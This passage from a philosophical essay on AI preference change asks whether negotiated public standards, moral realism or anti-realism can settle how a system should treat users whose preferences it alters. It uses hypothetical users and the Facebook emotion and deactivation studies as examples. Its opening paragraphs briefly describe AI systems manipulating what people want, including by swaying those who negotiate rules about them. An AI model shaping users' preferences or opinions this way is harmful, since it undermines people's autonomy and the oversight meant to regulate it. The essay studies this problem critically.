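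Existing roles may also be poor guides. An advertiser's job is to change what people want, so an AI system could be an excellent advertiser and influence people in exactly the ways that cause concern. Newer roles, such as the AI companion, have few settled standards. Negotiation could improve the standards, but companies can afford to send more negotiators than their users can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as part of a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it.

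AI systems can also influence the people who negotiate. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less and became less polarised. Neither study shows that a platform can dictate public opinion, but if AI systems help to form public views about AI, an agreement may partly reflect the influence it was supposed to regulate. To correct for this, the organisers would need to know which changes in the participants' views were legitimate, which is the question the agreement was supposed to settle.

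Christman discusses a similar problem for democratic government. In the liberal tradition, political power is legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse it, but few people have as much self-knowledge as some accounts of autonomy demand. He concludes that we should still treat citizens as the fundamental representatives of their own values, and ask them to reflect on those values when they give one another reasons. This allows the procedure to begin, but it also gives devoted Frank a say, and people would disagree about whether he should have one.

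For systems with millions of users, a public procedure for setting the rules about preference change seems better than leaving them to designers or to each user, because people who lose an argument about a public standard can reopen it. The rules would still depend on value judgments, but the people affected would have some control over those judgments.

### What follows if nothing is objectively valuable

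Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Moral anti-realists deny this, and an anti-realist may suspect that the whole difficulty comes from looking for a kind of authority that no preference could have. She may reason that if nothing is objectively valuable, a system can only serve the preferences people actually have, and a rule that does so is neutral.

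"The preferences people actually have" can refer to more than one set of preferences. Bob has one set before his conversion and another afterwards, and the system determines whether he converts. A rule that counts only his present preferences can lock him into them, as initial reward did, while one that counts his later preferences lets the system choose them. Both rules satisfy actual preferences, but they can lead to opposite actions.

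Even if no preference is objectively better than another, it also doesn't follow that a system should satisfy preferences at all. Saying that it should is itself a recommendation, and a consistent anti-realist can't call it objectively correct. She can say that she cares about people getting what they want, but that is her own attitude, though a widely shared one. If she also cares about people not being manipulated, she has to decide which concern matters more to her when influenced Bob asks for another video.

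None of this proves that anti-realism is false. A country has to decide which side of the road people drive on, but that doesn't make either side objectively correct. Similarly, a designer may need a value input and get it from an attitude, such as her own distaste for manipulation, natural Bob's wish to stay as he is, or the public's endorsement of a standard. The objective "satisfy preferences" is incomplete until someone's attitude has authority, and an anti-realist can accept that as easily as a realist.

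An anti-realist might prefer to derive the authority from something every agent shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Christine Korsgaard's view that people's obligations come from their "practical identities", the conceptions of themselves that guide their reflection. A parent, for example, has reasons that come from being a parent. Natural Bob and influenced Bob may have different practical identities and so different reasons, in which case appealing to those identities only restates the conflict between them. Korsgaard also thinks that everyone has a more general identity as a moral agent, with duties that don't depend on such differences. If she is right, the designer could have a duty not to manipulate Bob that holds for both natural Bob and influenced Bob. But an anti-realist may doubt that everyone has this identity, and the designer would still have to work out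 what the duty requires for Erin.

Realism wouldn't supply a neutral rule either. If a life spent on conspiracy theories really is worse, a system that acts on this fact sides with natural Bob, and influenced Bob will dispute that fact. A realist designer also needs a way to find out what is valuable, and people who believe in objective values disagree about them at least as much as everyone else. She can also doubt, as Carroll and colleagues do, that a single correct objective exists, if she thinks that several ways of weighing a person's selves are equally good.

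Realists and anti-realists differ over how a designer can go wrong. A realist can say that a whole society is mistaken about what to do for Frank, even if everyone in it agrees and has thought carefully. An anti-realist can say that the designer has misread people's attitudes or contradicted her own, or can personally reject what the society has decided.
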